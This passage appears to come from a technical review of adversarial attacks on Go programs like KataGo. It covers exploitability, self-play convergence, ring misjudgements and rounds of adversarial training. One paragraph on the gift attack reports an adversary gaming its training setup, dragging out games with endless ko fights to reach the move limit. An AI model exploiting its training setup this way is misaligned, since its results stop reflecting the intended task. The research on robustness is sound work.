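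The remaining option is to measure how hard an exploit is to find, which Timbers and colleagues propose as a better indicator of strength. This does separate the two chess players, because beating the one who always resigns requires no training. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the cyclic adversary took 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses a higher estimate of KataGo's own training, about 21,700 days on a V100 graphics processor, which lowers the adversary's share to 10 percent.

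The effort needed to find an exploit is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the attack method and the attacker's starting point, and it excludes the effort of using the exploit. A successful attack gives only an upper bound, since a better method might have needed less effort. Attack experiments therefore tend to make the victim look stronger than it is, by underestimating its exploitability and overestimating the effort needed to find an exploit.

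### Robustness short of perfect play

Tseng and colleagues wanted to test defences for Go programs, so they needed standards that a program could meet without playing perfectly. They proposed three, which they think also apply to AI agents outside Go.

Human robustness is the most carefully worked out alternative to exploitability. A program is human-robust if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill, making some of its decisions without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in. In Go, this means the program never loses a game that a human could have reliably won by stepping in for a while.

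In this definition, the observer tells people when to step in, so they don't have to foresee the program's blunders, but doesn't reveal how each blunder turned out. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. Tseng and colleagues give the example of beginners who waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which sometimes spoils an attack by accident. They would lose this protection as they improved. "Ordinary skill" comes from patent law, and replacing it with professional or world-champion skill makes the test stricter.

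KataGo and every other program that Tseng and colleagues tested clearly fail, because an amateur can defend against the attacks almost every time.

Losing to a much stronger Go program would not count as a failure, since a human who took over would also lose. This makes the standard achievable, unlike zero exploitability, but a human-robust program could still lose every game to an attack that no human would see through. The definition also has to specify the set of opponents. Otherwise, one could invent an opponent that no program can beat but that resigns as soon as it detects a human, and every program would fail against it.

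A system has training-compute robustness if training an adversary to beat it takes a large amount of compute. This affects whether a real attacker could carry out the attack. Tseng and colleagues report the adversary's training compute as a percentage of the victim's, which makes victims of different sizes easier to compare but can mislead. They trained one Go program of their own for 563 V100-days, and the adversary that beat it had used 467 percent of that compute. Most of the adversary's compute went into its earlier training against KataGo, and its extra training against the new victim took less compute than training the victim had. The ratio alone makes that program look much harder to exploit than KataGo.

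Inference-compute robustness, which the paper presents as more speculative, is a system's ability to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by computing for longer when it is in use. By this standard KataGo does well against the pass attack, which it defeats with a few dozen visits per move, but badly against the cyclic attack, which still won most games when KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much. This matters to users because they can add search without knowing which attack to expect.

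### Ratings

Claims that Go programs are superhuman rest mostly on match results, often summarised as Elo ratings. The Elo system gives each player a number R and predicts A's average score against B, counting 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, as

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Ratings are chosen to fit game results. They only rank players relative to each other, and Timbers and colleagues warn that the order can depend on who else is in the pool.

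Suppose four players enter a rock-paper-scissors tournament. One always plays rock, one always plays paper, one always plays scissors, and one chooses at random with equal odds. Over many rounds all four break even, so they get the same rating. But the random player has an exploitability of 0, and the others each have an exploitability of 1. If two more players who always play scissors join, the rock player rises to the top of the table without changing its strategy.

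No set of Elo ratings can describe both KataGo and the cyclic adversary properly. Under the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3 percent score against KataGo corresponds to a rating about 620 points higher than KataGo's, but its games against people put it at 17 kyu, far below KataGo. In a large pool of ordinary players, losses to one strange opponent would hardly affect KataGo's rating. The rating would still be a good forecast of its results against everyone else in the pool, but not against someone who has studied KataGo in order to beat it.

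### Shin Jin-seo's match

Shin Jin-seo's July 2026 match against KataGo tested ordinary playing strength. The two-stone head start was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo was limited to 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

Even so, Shin resigned the opening game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). In game two, Shin chose a long standard opening sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. According to 羊城晚报, Shin said the middle of the game was so difficult that defeat seemed likely at one point. Shin won that game by 4.5 points and then won the deciding game.

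The result suggests that, under these time limits, the best human needs a head start of roughly two stones to have a real chance. Three games are too few to show much more, since two wins are compatible with a true winning chance anywhere from about 10 to 99 percent. According to the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as cited by 观察者网, KataGo had previously dominated professionals who had the same handicap.

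Pelrine beat KataGo without a handicap years before Shin did, but PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first human to defeat it. The Korean report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) more narrowly describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

Shin's wins aren't evidence about KataGo's exploitability, though. A game with two extra stones has its own value, and with perfect play the side that gets them almost certainly wins. KataGo therefore started each game in a position worth −1, the lowest possible value, and even a perfect player in its place could have lost. Only Shin's loss in the first game shows a mistake, because Shin started that game from a winning position.

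## When self-play converges, and which conditions fail in practice

Mathematicians proved more than seventy years ago that a simple form of learning from repeated play leads to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. KataGo's training resembles that procedure, so its losses need an explanation.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed the procedure, called fictitious play, at the RAND Corporation in 1949 as a way to compute the value of a game. Two players play the same game repeatedly. Each treats the frequencies of the opponent's past choices as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. Brown conjectured that this would find the value, and Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved it for every finite two-player zero-sum game. This means that the NashConv of the players' average strategies shrinks to zero.

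Robinson's theorem applies only to zero-sum games, so it doesn't cover prover–verifier games, which are not zero-sum as a whole. According to *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007), people once hoped the averages would always converge, until Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum game with three options per player where they do not.

If both players in rock-paper-scissors always choose the best response to the opponent's past moves, the frequency of each move converges to the equilibrium value of one third, but the moves themselves keep cycling. Suppose both start with rock and, when two options are equally good, take the one they did not just play. They then both play rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and continue cycling in runs of three.

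| After round | Latest choice | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Exploitability of latest choice | Exploitability of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | paper | 1 / 2 / 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 6 | scissors | 1 / 2 / 3 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 9 | rock | 4 / 2 / 3 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 15 | scissors | 4 / 5 / 6 | 1 | 0.07 |

After t rounds, the average of a player's past choices has an exploitability of 1/t, but the latest choice never becomes less exploitable. To benefit from the theorem, the player has to pick at random from all its past choices instead of using the newest one.

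Plain self-play doesn't keep earlier versions of the agent as opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new version is a best response to the one before it, the sequence cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever. Every version beats its predecessor, so anyone who watched only those matches would think the agent was constantly improving.

Learning in small steps does not prevent this cycling. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that when players in a zero-sum game shift gradually towards options that have done well, almost every path their strategies take keeps coming back arbitrarily close to where it started. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) describes the same pattern for a wide family of learning methods, in which the average strategy converges while the strategy in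 use keeps returning close to where it started.

The usual remedy is to penalise a strategy for moving too far from a reference strategy. If the reference is fixed, self-play leads only to the equilibrium of the game as modified by the penalty. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, instead uses a snapshot that it updates periodically. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) uses the running average as the reference and proves that the latest strategy converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. In the paper's experiments, this helped only in games where plain self-play cycles.

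Even guaranteed convergence can be slow. Robinson's proof works up from smaller payoff tables to larger ones, and its bound on the number of rounds grows very quickly with table size. For rock-paper-scissors, the bound guarantees a NashConv below 0.1 only after about 2.6 billion rounds. The run in the table gets there in 21 rounds, so the bound is very loose for this game, and it gives no useful guarantee for a large one.

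### From single choices to whole games

Robinson's theorem covers Go in principle, since one can treat a complete plan for the game as a single choice, but there are too many plans for this to be practical. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) put the number above 10^567 for tic-tac-toe alone.

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, found a way to run fictitious play without listing plans. Their version stores move probabilities for each situation a player can face and averages those directly. The average has to take account of how often each strategy gets into the situation. Let α be the overall weight of the new best response, and let x_old and x_new be the probabilities that the player's own moves lead to this situation under the old average and under the new best response. The best response's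 moves there then get the weight

α · x_new / ((1 − α) · x_old + α · x_new).

Suppose the new best response has an overall weight of 10 percent and always heads for a situation that the old average heads for 1 percent of the time. Its weight in that situation is 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1), or about 92 percent. This is the probability that a player who picked a strategy at random according to the overall weights, and then arrived in that situation, would be using the new one.

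With this weighting, Heinrich and colleagues extend Robinson's result to sequential games. Their theorem allows imperfect best responses, provided the errors shrink to zero over time. The exact version must process every state of the game in every round, so they also built a version that learns from sampled games. This version uses reinforcement learning to approximate best responses and a second learning step to track the average strategy.

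In a poker endgame with about 10 million states, where some hands were much likelier than others, the sampled version brought NashConv down to 0.11 in 30 seconds, while the exact version was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. Sampling was faster because it concentrated computation on situations that were likely to come up. Whether the sampled version is guaranteed to converge with limited computation per round was left open.

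### Why Go should be easier

Go has no hidden information, so cycling like that in rock-paper-scissors is not a good explanation for KataGo's weaknesses. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, use matching pennies to illustrate the difference hidden information makes. Ben needs to randomise if he has to choose without seeing Anna's coin, but if he sees it first, he just shows the other side.

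With perfect information, a simple procedure would reach optimal play. It starts from any strategy, works out exactly how the game would end under that strategy after each legal move in every position, and switches everywhere to the best move. After one step, the program plays correctly in every position where the next move ends the game. After two steps, it also plays correctly wherever at most two moves remain, because it now evaluates the final move correctly. The usual computer rules forbid recreating an earlier board position, so every game must end. Once the number of steps reaches the length of the longest possible game, play is optimal from every position. The procedure doesn't need to average strategies and can keep only the latest one.

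KataGo's training loop imitates this procedure. Wang and colleagues note that each training step is meant to improve the policy. But the argument above relies on conditions that no real training run meets.

One condition for convergence is that training must cover every position, or at least every position an opponent could force. KataGo's 57 million games contain about 17 billion positions, using a high estimate of 300 moves per game, while Go has around 10^170. KataGo's evaluation of a new position therefore depends almost entirely on its resemblance to positions in training, so the network must also generalise correctly. It can do so only if some setting of its parameters gives the right answers. A network of fixed size and design may have no such setting, in which case more games won't help.

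The improvement step is also inexact. It searches at most about a thousand positions and uses the network itself to evaluate them, so the search can fail to correct the network's errors.

Finally, the guarantees describe the long run, but training is finite. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, a paper on attacking teams of AI agents, attribute adversarial policies to self-play's inability to guarantee an equilibrium in finite training. They add that finding equilibria is computationally hard in general. That is not the obstacle in Go, because two-player zero-sum games are among the easy cases relative to their size. Fan and Farina cite proofs that one form of self-play, with a penalty like those Savcı studies, reaches an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. But Go has so many states that this bound offers no practical guarantee.

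More computing power would help with some of these problems, but it would not obviously widen the range of positions covered in training. Those positions come from the program's own games, and as a program gets better at Go, it stops playing the moves it rates as bad.

### How training can stop at the wrong place

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose White can play an ordinary move or an odd one. After the ordinary move the game is level, and two copies of the program win half the time each, so the move is worth 0 to White. The odd move loses if Black finds the one correct reply, and otherwise it wins. If Black finds the reply with probability q, the odd move is worth

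q × (−1) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 2q.

Early in training, White plays the odd move often and Black learns to answer it. When q reaches 0.95, the odd move is worth −0.9. The network's value estimate reflects this, so White stops playing the move.

The position after the odd move then stops appearing in the training games, so Black gets no more practice at the reply. The network still changes because training on other positions adjusts the same parameters. Suppose this gradually lowers q to 0.1. The odd move is now worth 0.8 to White, but the value estimate has also had no new games to train on, and it stays near −0.9. White keeps playing the ordinary move and the results match the predictions, so training doesn't correct the error.

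Training no longer changes the two strategies, but they are not an equilibrium, since White could gain 0.8 by switching to the odd move. White's current play is optimal against a perfect opponent, so the weakness is entirely in Black's reply to the odd move. The program doesn't discover this weakness because it misjudges the odd move when playing White. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The players hold a false belief about what would happen if someone deviated, and the belief is never tested because nobody deviates.

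Search would find the mistake if White's search followed one of Black's wrong replies all the way to a win for White, or if the network correctly evaluated the position after that reply. If the network still rates the position as good for Black, the search just confirms the old estimate, much as KataGo's search did with the rings.

Random exploration also helps, but only with short deviations. If noise makes White try the odd move in 1 percent of games, Black gets regular practice and probably keeps the right reply. But if the win requires ten odd moves in a row, each with a 1 percent chance, the full sequence would come up once in 10^20 games. The cyclic attack takes far more than ten moves to set up.

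Exact fictitious play would not get stuck here, because it computes White's best response to the replies Black actually makes. White would return to the odd move as soon as Black's average reply became bad enough. Victim-play works for a similar reason. The adversary plays real games against the frozen victim and learns from them that the odd move wins.

In the example, Black forgets something it once knew, but it isn't clear that KataGo did. The weak early checkpoint sometimes survived the cyclic attack, but seemingly by luck, which suggests that KataGo may never have learned to recognise the danger. The weakness can persist in this case too, because self-play tends not to try a plan that the network has wrongly rated as losing from the start.

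A plateau in self-play shows only that the program has stopped finding improvements in games against itself, so it is not evidence of equilibrium. Matches against earlier versions add little, since those versions mostly avoid the same moves the finished program avoids. Training an opponent to beat the finished program would give better evidence.

### When beating the last version isn't progress

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play assumes a win over the current version is a sign of general improvement, which is right only if the game is transitive enough.

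In the simplest transitive game, every agent v has a rating f(v), and the result of a match between v and w is f(v) − f(w). An agent therefore does better against every opponent by raising its own rating. Purely cyclic games are the opposite extreme, because each agent's results average to zero over all opponents. One example is the disc game, where an agent is a point (v₁, v₂) in a disc and its result against w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Any agent away from the centre loses to others less than half a turn clockwise from it, and the best response to it is on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise. Starting from the rim, self-play with exact best responses returns to the same point after four steps. The agent at the centre draws with everyone and is the only one that cannot be exploited.

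Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Among KataGo, the cyclic adversary and a human amateur, the results are almost entirely cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary's average result against KataGo is 0.946. Rounding KataGo's result against the amateur and the amateur's result against the adversary to 1 gives transitive ratings of 0.018 for KataGo, 0 for the amateur and −0.018 for the adversary. On these ratings alone, the matches would be nearly level. The cyclic part contributes about 0.98 to the winner's result in each match.

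The split depends on who is in the pool, and the transitive part would make up most of it in a pool of thousands of ordinary players. But Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Someone who has only seen rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better choice. Go players were in much the same position before the attacks on KataGo.

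### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues gave a reason to think that cycles would not matter much for a program as strong as KataGo. They propose that games people enjoy playing are shaped like a spinning top, where height stands for general skill and width for the amount of non-transitivity at that level. There are few ways to play extremely badly, many mediocre styles that beat one another in cycles, and fewer and fewer styles towards optimal play. If this is right, self-play may cycle at first but should settle down as the program improves.

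The wide middle does exist. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each of which beats the next. In the proof, both players first encode an identification number in the stones they place on their own half of the board. They then look up who is supposed to win and play accordingly, losing on purpose if necessary. These strategies are weak and unlike sensible play, but they show how much room Go has for cycles.

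The evidence for the narrow top is experimental. For most of their games, the team generated about 1,000 agents per game, using standard search methods with different depths and random seeds, and included some agents that try to lose. To measure width, they found an equilibrium among all the agents, set aside the agents used in it as the first cluster, and repeated this with the rest. The clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank towards both ends. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on Chinese chess, reports a similar shape in more than 10,000 online games, with non-transitivity strongest in the middle of the rating range.

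For Go, however, Czarnecki and colleagues used only 3×3 and 4×4 boards, which are far too small for the cyclic attack, and none of their Go agents had trained to beat a particular opponent. A sample of agents that all play generally sensible (or deliberately bad) Go would probably not include a strategy like the cyclic adversary's.

Wang and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the hypothesis. They argue that it implies matches involving a program as capable as KataGo should be mostly transitive, but they found a large cycle. The cycle counts against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which skill comes in layers and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Under that version, KataGo, its adversary and the amateur would all have to share a layer. The looser clustering method doesn't separate them either, since an equilibrium among just these three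 would use the amateur about 32 percent of the time.

But KataGo may be further down the top than its results against people suggested. The attacks don't show that the top is wide near optimal play, because an optimal Go player never loses with the winning colour and so can't be part of a cycle like this one, whatever the shape of the rest of the game. When Czarnecki and colleagues sketch which parts of the top various famous AI systems had to explore, they explicitly assume that those projects produced approximately the best agents possible. The Go attacks undermine that assumption, and so also the hope that a superhuman program has got past the cycles.

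Under this defence, any cycle found among strong programs just means that they weren't near the top, so we can learn little from the hypothesis about any program whose distance from optimal play is unknown, which includes every full-size Go program. The hypothesis may still describe ordinary competition well, since players who are all trying to play good Go seem to fall into a fairly stable order. But that order doesn't protect a program from an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Some researchers therefore train populations of agents, including some trained only to exploit the others.

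## Why the programs misjudge ring-shaped groups

Training against a population of opponents would help most if the ring error persists because of self-play. If the error instead comes from the network's design, or from the way neural networks learn in general, new opponents alone might not remove it.

### Why search inherits the error

KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays high until just before it loses the ring. Wang and colleagues compared its predictions with the actual results and found that, in games the adversary won, the prediction error stayed high until 40 to 50 moves before the end, then fell to about the level of ordinary self-play games. Sometimes the estimate swung wildly before it settled. In one game this happened during a ko, a fight in which players keep recapturing single stones in the same place.

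More search helps only partly, because the search relies on the same network. It gets correct information only from lines that reach the capture, or come close enough for the network to recognise it. Even then, the correction can be slow. Suppose KataGo examines 4,096 positions, and 100 of them come after the capture and get the correct value of −1. If the network gives the rest 0.98, which corresponds to a 99 percent chance of winning, the average is still 0.93. The search will shift towards the capturing line because it favours the opponent, but only after enough visits.

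Wang and colleagues examined six lost positions in which KataGo's decisive mistake came only three moves before the capture. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a correct move in five of them. In the sixth, it failed with one million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million. The ring was already on the board in these positions, so search must have improved KataGo's judgement. This answers a possible objection to the match results, that a program that searches more might win more often simply because it forms fewer rings.

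### David Wu's local rule

KataGo and the other open-source programs that lost to the cyclic attack use convolutional networks, and the closed-source ones probably do too. Each layer of such a network combines the information at every point on the board with that of its immediate neighbours, so information mostly travels one point per layer. In comments on a 2023 essay, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator David Wu explained how this could produce the ring error.

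To judge whether a group is safe, the network needs a way to count its liberties. Wu suggests that it passes running totals from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of three from the east, it passes four to the west. This works well in a group without loops, but in a ring the totals keep going round, and the network counts the same liberties again.

For example, 20 stones along the edge of a six-by-six square form a ring. Suppose they have three liberties in total. After 40 steps, the totals have travelled around the ring twice in each direction, so a stone could end up with a count of about 12. A group with 12 liberties would win most races to capture, and KataGo would not need to defend it.

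A correct method would have to track which liberties it has already counted. Wu expects this to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity, with very little benefit in ordinary games. He estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small rings, such as the stones around a single-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and training games are full of them.

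Wu tested the idea by editing positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement went away. The essay's author doubted that the idea fully explained the misjudgement, since KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his theory, because KataGo fails consistently only when there is a large ring. He also tried test positions on three other convolutional programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three made the same mistake. He was more than 70 percent confident that the main reason is convolution combined with a shortage of examples.

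### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in KataGo's activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes and passes on. They took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it without affecting the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the original and altered boards very differently.

The clearest difference was at layer 26 of about 40. Each layer has 256 channels, or separate maps of the board, and two or three of those in layer 26 changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. The same channels stood out when the team kept the board fixed and compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on ring positions. The effect was weaker when the ring was safe anyway, and it disappeared in a control where the ring was broken both before and after the stone was changed.

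This is good evidence that the network responds to the ring rather than just to a complicated position. But it doesn't confirm that the network counts liberties twice, because nobody has worked out what these channels compute. A change across the whole board looks more like an estimate of who is winning than a count of one group's liberties. The two versions of KataGo also start to differ sharply around layer 21, so Wang and colleagues warn that layer 26 may only show the effects of an earlier error.

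No later study seems to have traced the ring error further. The closest recent work, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), examines chess puzzles in which the middle layers of the Leela network find the right move but the final output is a different one. The network's learned preference for safety overrides the solution, and weakening that preference recovered most of the lost solutions. If KataGo works similarly, it may contain a correct judgement of the ring that later layers override. That would be a different fault from the one Wu describes, and the activation study cannot show which one KataGo has.

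### A Go program without convolution

Wu made no prediction about transformers, the type of network used in most language models. In a transformer, any two parts of the board can exchange information in a single layer, so the network does not need to pass totals along a chain of stones. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small square patches. They kept KataGo's inputs and outputs and closely followed its training method. The program learned only from games played by transformers, so it could not have picked up the error by imitating a convolutional program.

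The team trained it for only 563 V100-days but estimates that, at 32,768 visits per move, it is about as strong as the best professionals. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, at 65,536 visits it also won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards, where information has much less far to travel.

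Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness. They have shown that a program without convolution can have it, but the two kinds of network could still fail for different reasons. As a control, the team therefore trained a small convolutional network with the same settings. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, which suggests a shared flaw. But that adversary's training started from the one that beat KataGo, so it may have kept its skill against convolutional networks. The 2.5 percent result is better evidence of a shared flaw, as are the adversary's few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

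Network design still seems to matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) introduces a hybrid network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks, and compares it with a purely convolutional network of the same depth. Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players. The original cyclic adversary played each network 720 times, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70 percent of the games and the hybrid lost 24 percent.

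The hybrid was also better at predicting who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. On the ring positions, its mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. But predicting 0, or undecided, for every point would give an error of only 1, so the hybrid was still unreliable. The adversary also hadn't trained against the hybrid. Given how much further training helped against the pure transformer, a dedicated attacker could probably achieve well over 24 percent.

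One transformer's failure does not show that every alternative to convolution would fail, because pure transformers may just be a poor fit for Go. On a 9-by-9 board, Ju and colleagues gave several small networks the same amount of self-play and tested them against a set of KataGo networks. The pure transformer won 40 percent of its games, the convolutional network 55 percent and the best hybrid 61 percent. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would judge rings correctly.

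### An opponent with the same blind spot

Convolution alone does not explain the error, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. Training can correct KataGo's misjudgment that a ring is safe only if an opponent captures the ring. In self-play, the opponent is a copy that also rates the ring as safe, so it is unlikely to attack. The ring then survives, which seems to confirm the rating. The odd move in the earlier example also went unpunished, but here both players misjudge the same position.

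The transformer's training fits this explanation. Both it and the convolutional control were vulnerable to the cyclic attack early on, and neither showed any sign of becoming less vulnerable as it got stronger. The transformer also lost one of its professional games after misplaying the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that older Go programs were known to handle badly. KataGo had learned to handle this opening from specially chosen training positions, which the transformer never saw.

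The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games, not self-play, also did badly on rings. It might have lost some of those games through general weakness, but its large prediction error shows that it often assigned points to the wrong player. So a program can make this error without training on self-play. Large rings are rare in human games as well as in self-play games, and a shortage of examples would explain both results.

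Wu's comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* give another reason to doubt that the shared blind spot is the main problem. KataGo's public training run had begun starting at most a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions with rings. Within two months, KataGo's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically. These games were still between copies of the same network, so copies can learn about rings from each other once the rings are on the board, probably because their search sometimes reaches the capture. The bigger problem seems to be that self-play so rarely produces these positions.

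Architecture and self-play could also combine to cause the error. Another comment on that essay describes a hypothetical network that can't recognise rings in general but can learn to avoid them in one corner. When the adversary moves to a different corner, the network learns to avoid rings there but forgets how to avoid them in the first, and the cycle continues indefinitely.

### Is it deep learning in general?

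Tseng and colleagues also leave open a broader explanation, that any neural network trained on examples may settle on a rule that works in common cases and fails in rare ones. Other parts of Go offer some support for this. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a rare trick in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures back. In a problem where Black can save a group this way, an AlphaZero-style network put the value for White at 0.99, close to certain success. The paper suggests that such patterns may be too uncommon in the training data.

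At least one language model that plays Go also has trouble with liberties. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether the model could tell when a move leaves a group with exactly one liberty, using 1,000 pairs of positions in which the same move does so on only one board. The model got both boards right in only 14.6 percent of pairs and answered yes to both in 58.1 percent. It may have learned to recognise groups that are short of liberties without learning to count the liberties. This is only weak evidence about KataGo, which is a very different system.

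The explanation that deep learning in general is to blame is hard to test, because every superhuman Go program uses it and there is nothing to compare them with. It also doesn't predict that the programs would fail on rings rather than on some other unusual shape.

Wu's combination of causes seems the best supported, with the shortage of examples mattering more than convolution. The existing experiments can't settle this, because the transformer and the hybrid differed in their training data and in the attacks they faced as well as in their design. A cleaner test would be to train several kinds of network on the same sets of games, one with many rings and one with few, and then train a new adversary against each network. If a shortage of examples is the main cause, adding rings to the training games should remove the weakness, provided what a network learns from some rings carries over to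 others.

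## Training against the attacks

The KataGo project has been adding rings to its training games since December 2022. Separately, some of the researchers behind the original attacks put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the copy learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, then lost to a newly trained one.

### Ring positions in KataGo's own training

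The project began with hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. According to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08 percent of self-play games started from one of these positions. Online players kept finding other rings that KataGo misjudged, and as the project added them, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

KataGo learned unevenly from these games. In early 2023, a contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on a Go server's forum, posted test positions in which a ring-shaped group should live, with graphs of successive networks' evaluations. The estimated chance of winning should have been above 90 percent in every position, but the estimates were scattered. The policy output improved faster than the value output. Partway through training, many of the estimates dropped sharply because the network had overcorrected and now rated safe rings as likely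 to die too. Still, KataGo could now correct itself after about 5,000 visits in positions that had once required millions.

By May 2023 the original attack no longer worked. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that the newest network won 94.1 percent of 2,000 games against the original adversary without any search. The team then trained the adversary against this network for another 168 million steps, after which it won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. The adversary still used a ring, but had moved it from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

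The December 2023 network had trained on rings for more than twice as long. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that beat it in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from this adversary's games to the training data, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3 percent. Tseng's team then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536.

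This last attack started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and took only 293 V100-days of new training, about 0.7 percent of the compute used to train the network it beat. It won 35 percent of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network. So KataGo was probably already vulnerable to the larger ring in December, and the positions added in February did not fix this.

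Pelrine could still use these attacks by hand. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a win against the December network at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts. KataGo had kept defending just in time. Pelrine finally won by threatening to capture some other stones, which looked like an ordinary valuable move but also filled liberties of the ring. The larger ring was easier for a person to use, and Pelrine won with it at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

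### The gift attack

The December 2023 network also had a weakness that does not involve rings. Suppose White has a single stone in a cramped space next to a black group. White adds a second stone beside it, and Black captures both with one move. Superko, the rule against repeating positions, then stops White from capturing Black's new stone straight away, because that would leave a single white stone again and recreate the position from just before White added the second. White has given away two stones, and Black can use the next move to turn the space into an eye.

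The adversary arranges the board so that this eye brings one of its dead groups back to life. *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo played with 512 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm. At move 263 the adversary made one eye for a large group at the top, so another gift there would give the group its second eye. KataGo made that gift at move 344 and could not recapture, so the group lived. It made the same mistake on the left side at move 366, which decided the game.

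Tseng and colleagues measured a 91 percent win rate for this adversary at 512 visits, after training that used 6 percent as much compute as the victim's. To encourage it to find a new attack, they started it from a checkpoint of the original adversary saved before that one had discovered rings. At one point it instead learned to exploit a flaw in the training setup, dragging out 59 percent of its games with endless ko fights until they hit the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. The team stopped this by penalizing such games more than any ordinary loss.

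KataGo's mistake is odd because it had trained under superko rules, and its input marks the moves that superko forbids. The gift would gain White nothing even without the rule. But superko rarely affects the result of a normal game, so the network had few chances to learn when it matters. After the team reported the attack, David Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, so training on rings probably did not create the weakness.

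The gift, the capture and the forbidden recapture take only three moves, which may be why more search helps so much against this attack. Pelrine carried it out by hand only when KataGo used a single visit per move. At 256 and 512 visits, he could set up the shapes, but KataGo never gave up the stones. Training also stopped this particular version of the attack. After the project added positions from the gift adversary's games to the training data, that adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

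### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer kept the share of ring games small, but Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up more ordinary strength for a program that was harder to exploit. They started with the June 2022 KataGo network, which had never trained on ring positions, as the victim and the original cyclic adversary as its opponent. In each round, the victim trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising, and then the adversary trained against a frozen copy of the new victim. The victim played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general play.

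Each new victim soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it was training against, at 256 visits per move. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because games from those rounds stayed in its training data. But the victims rarely reached 100 percent, even though these adversaries play very poor Go.

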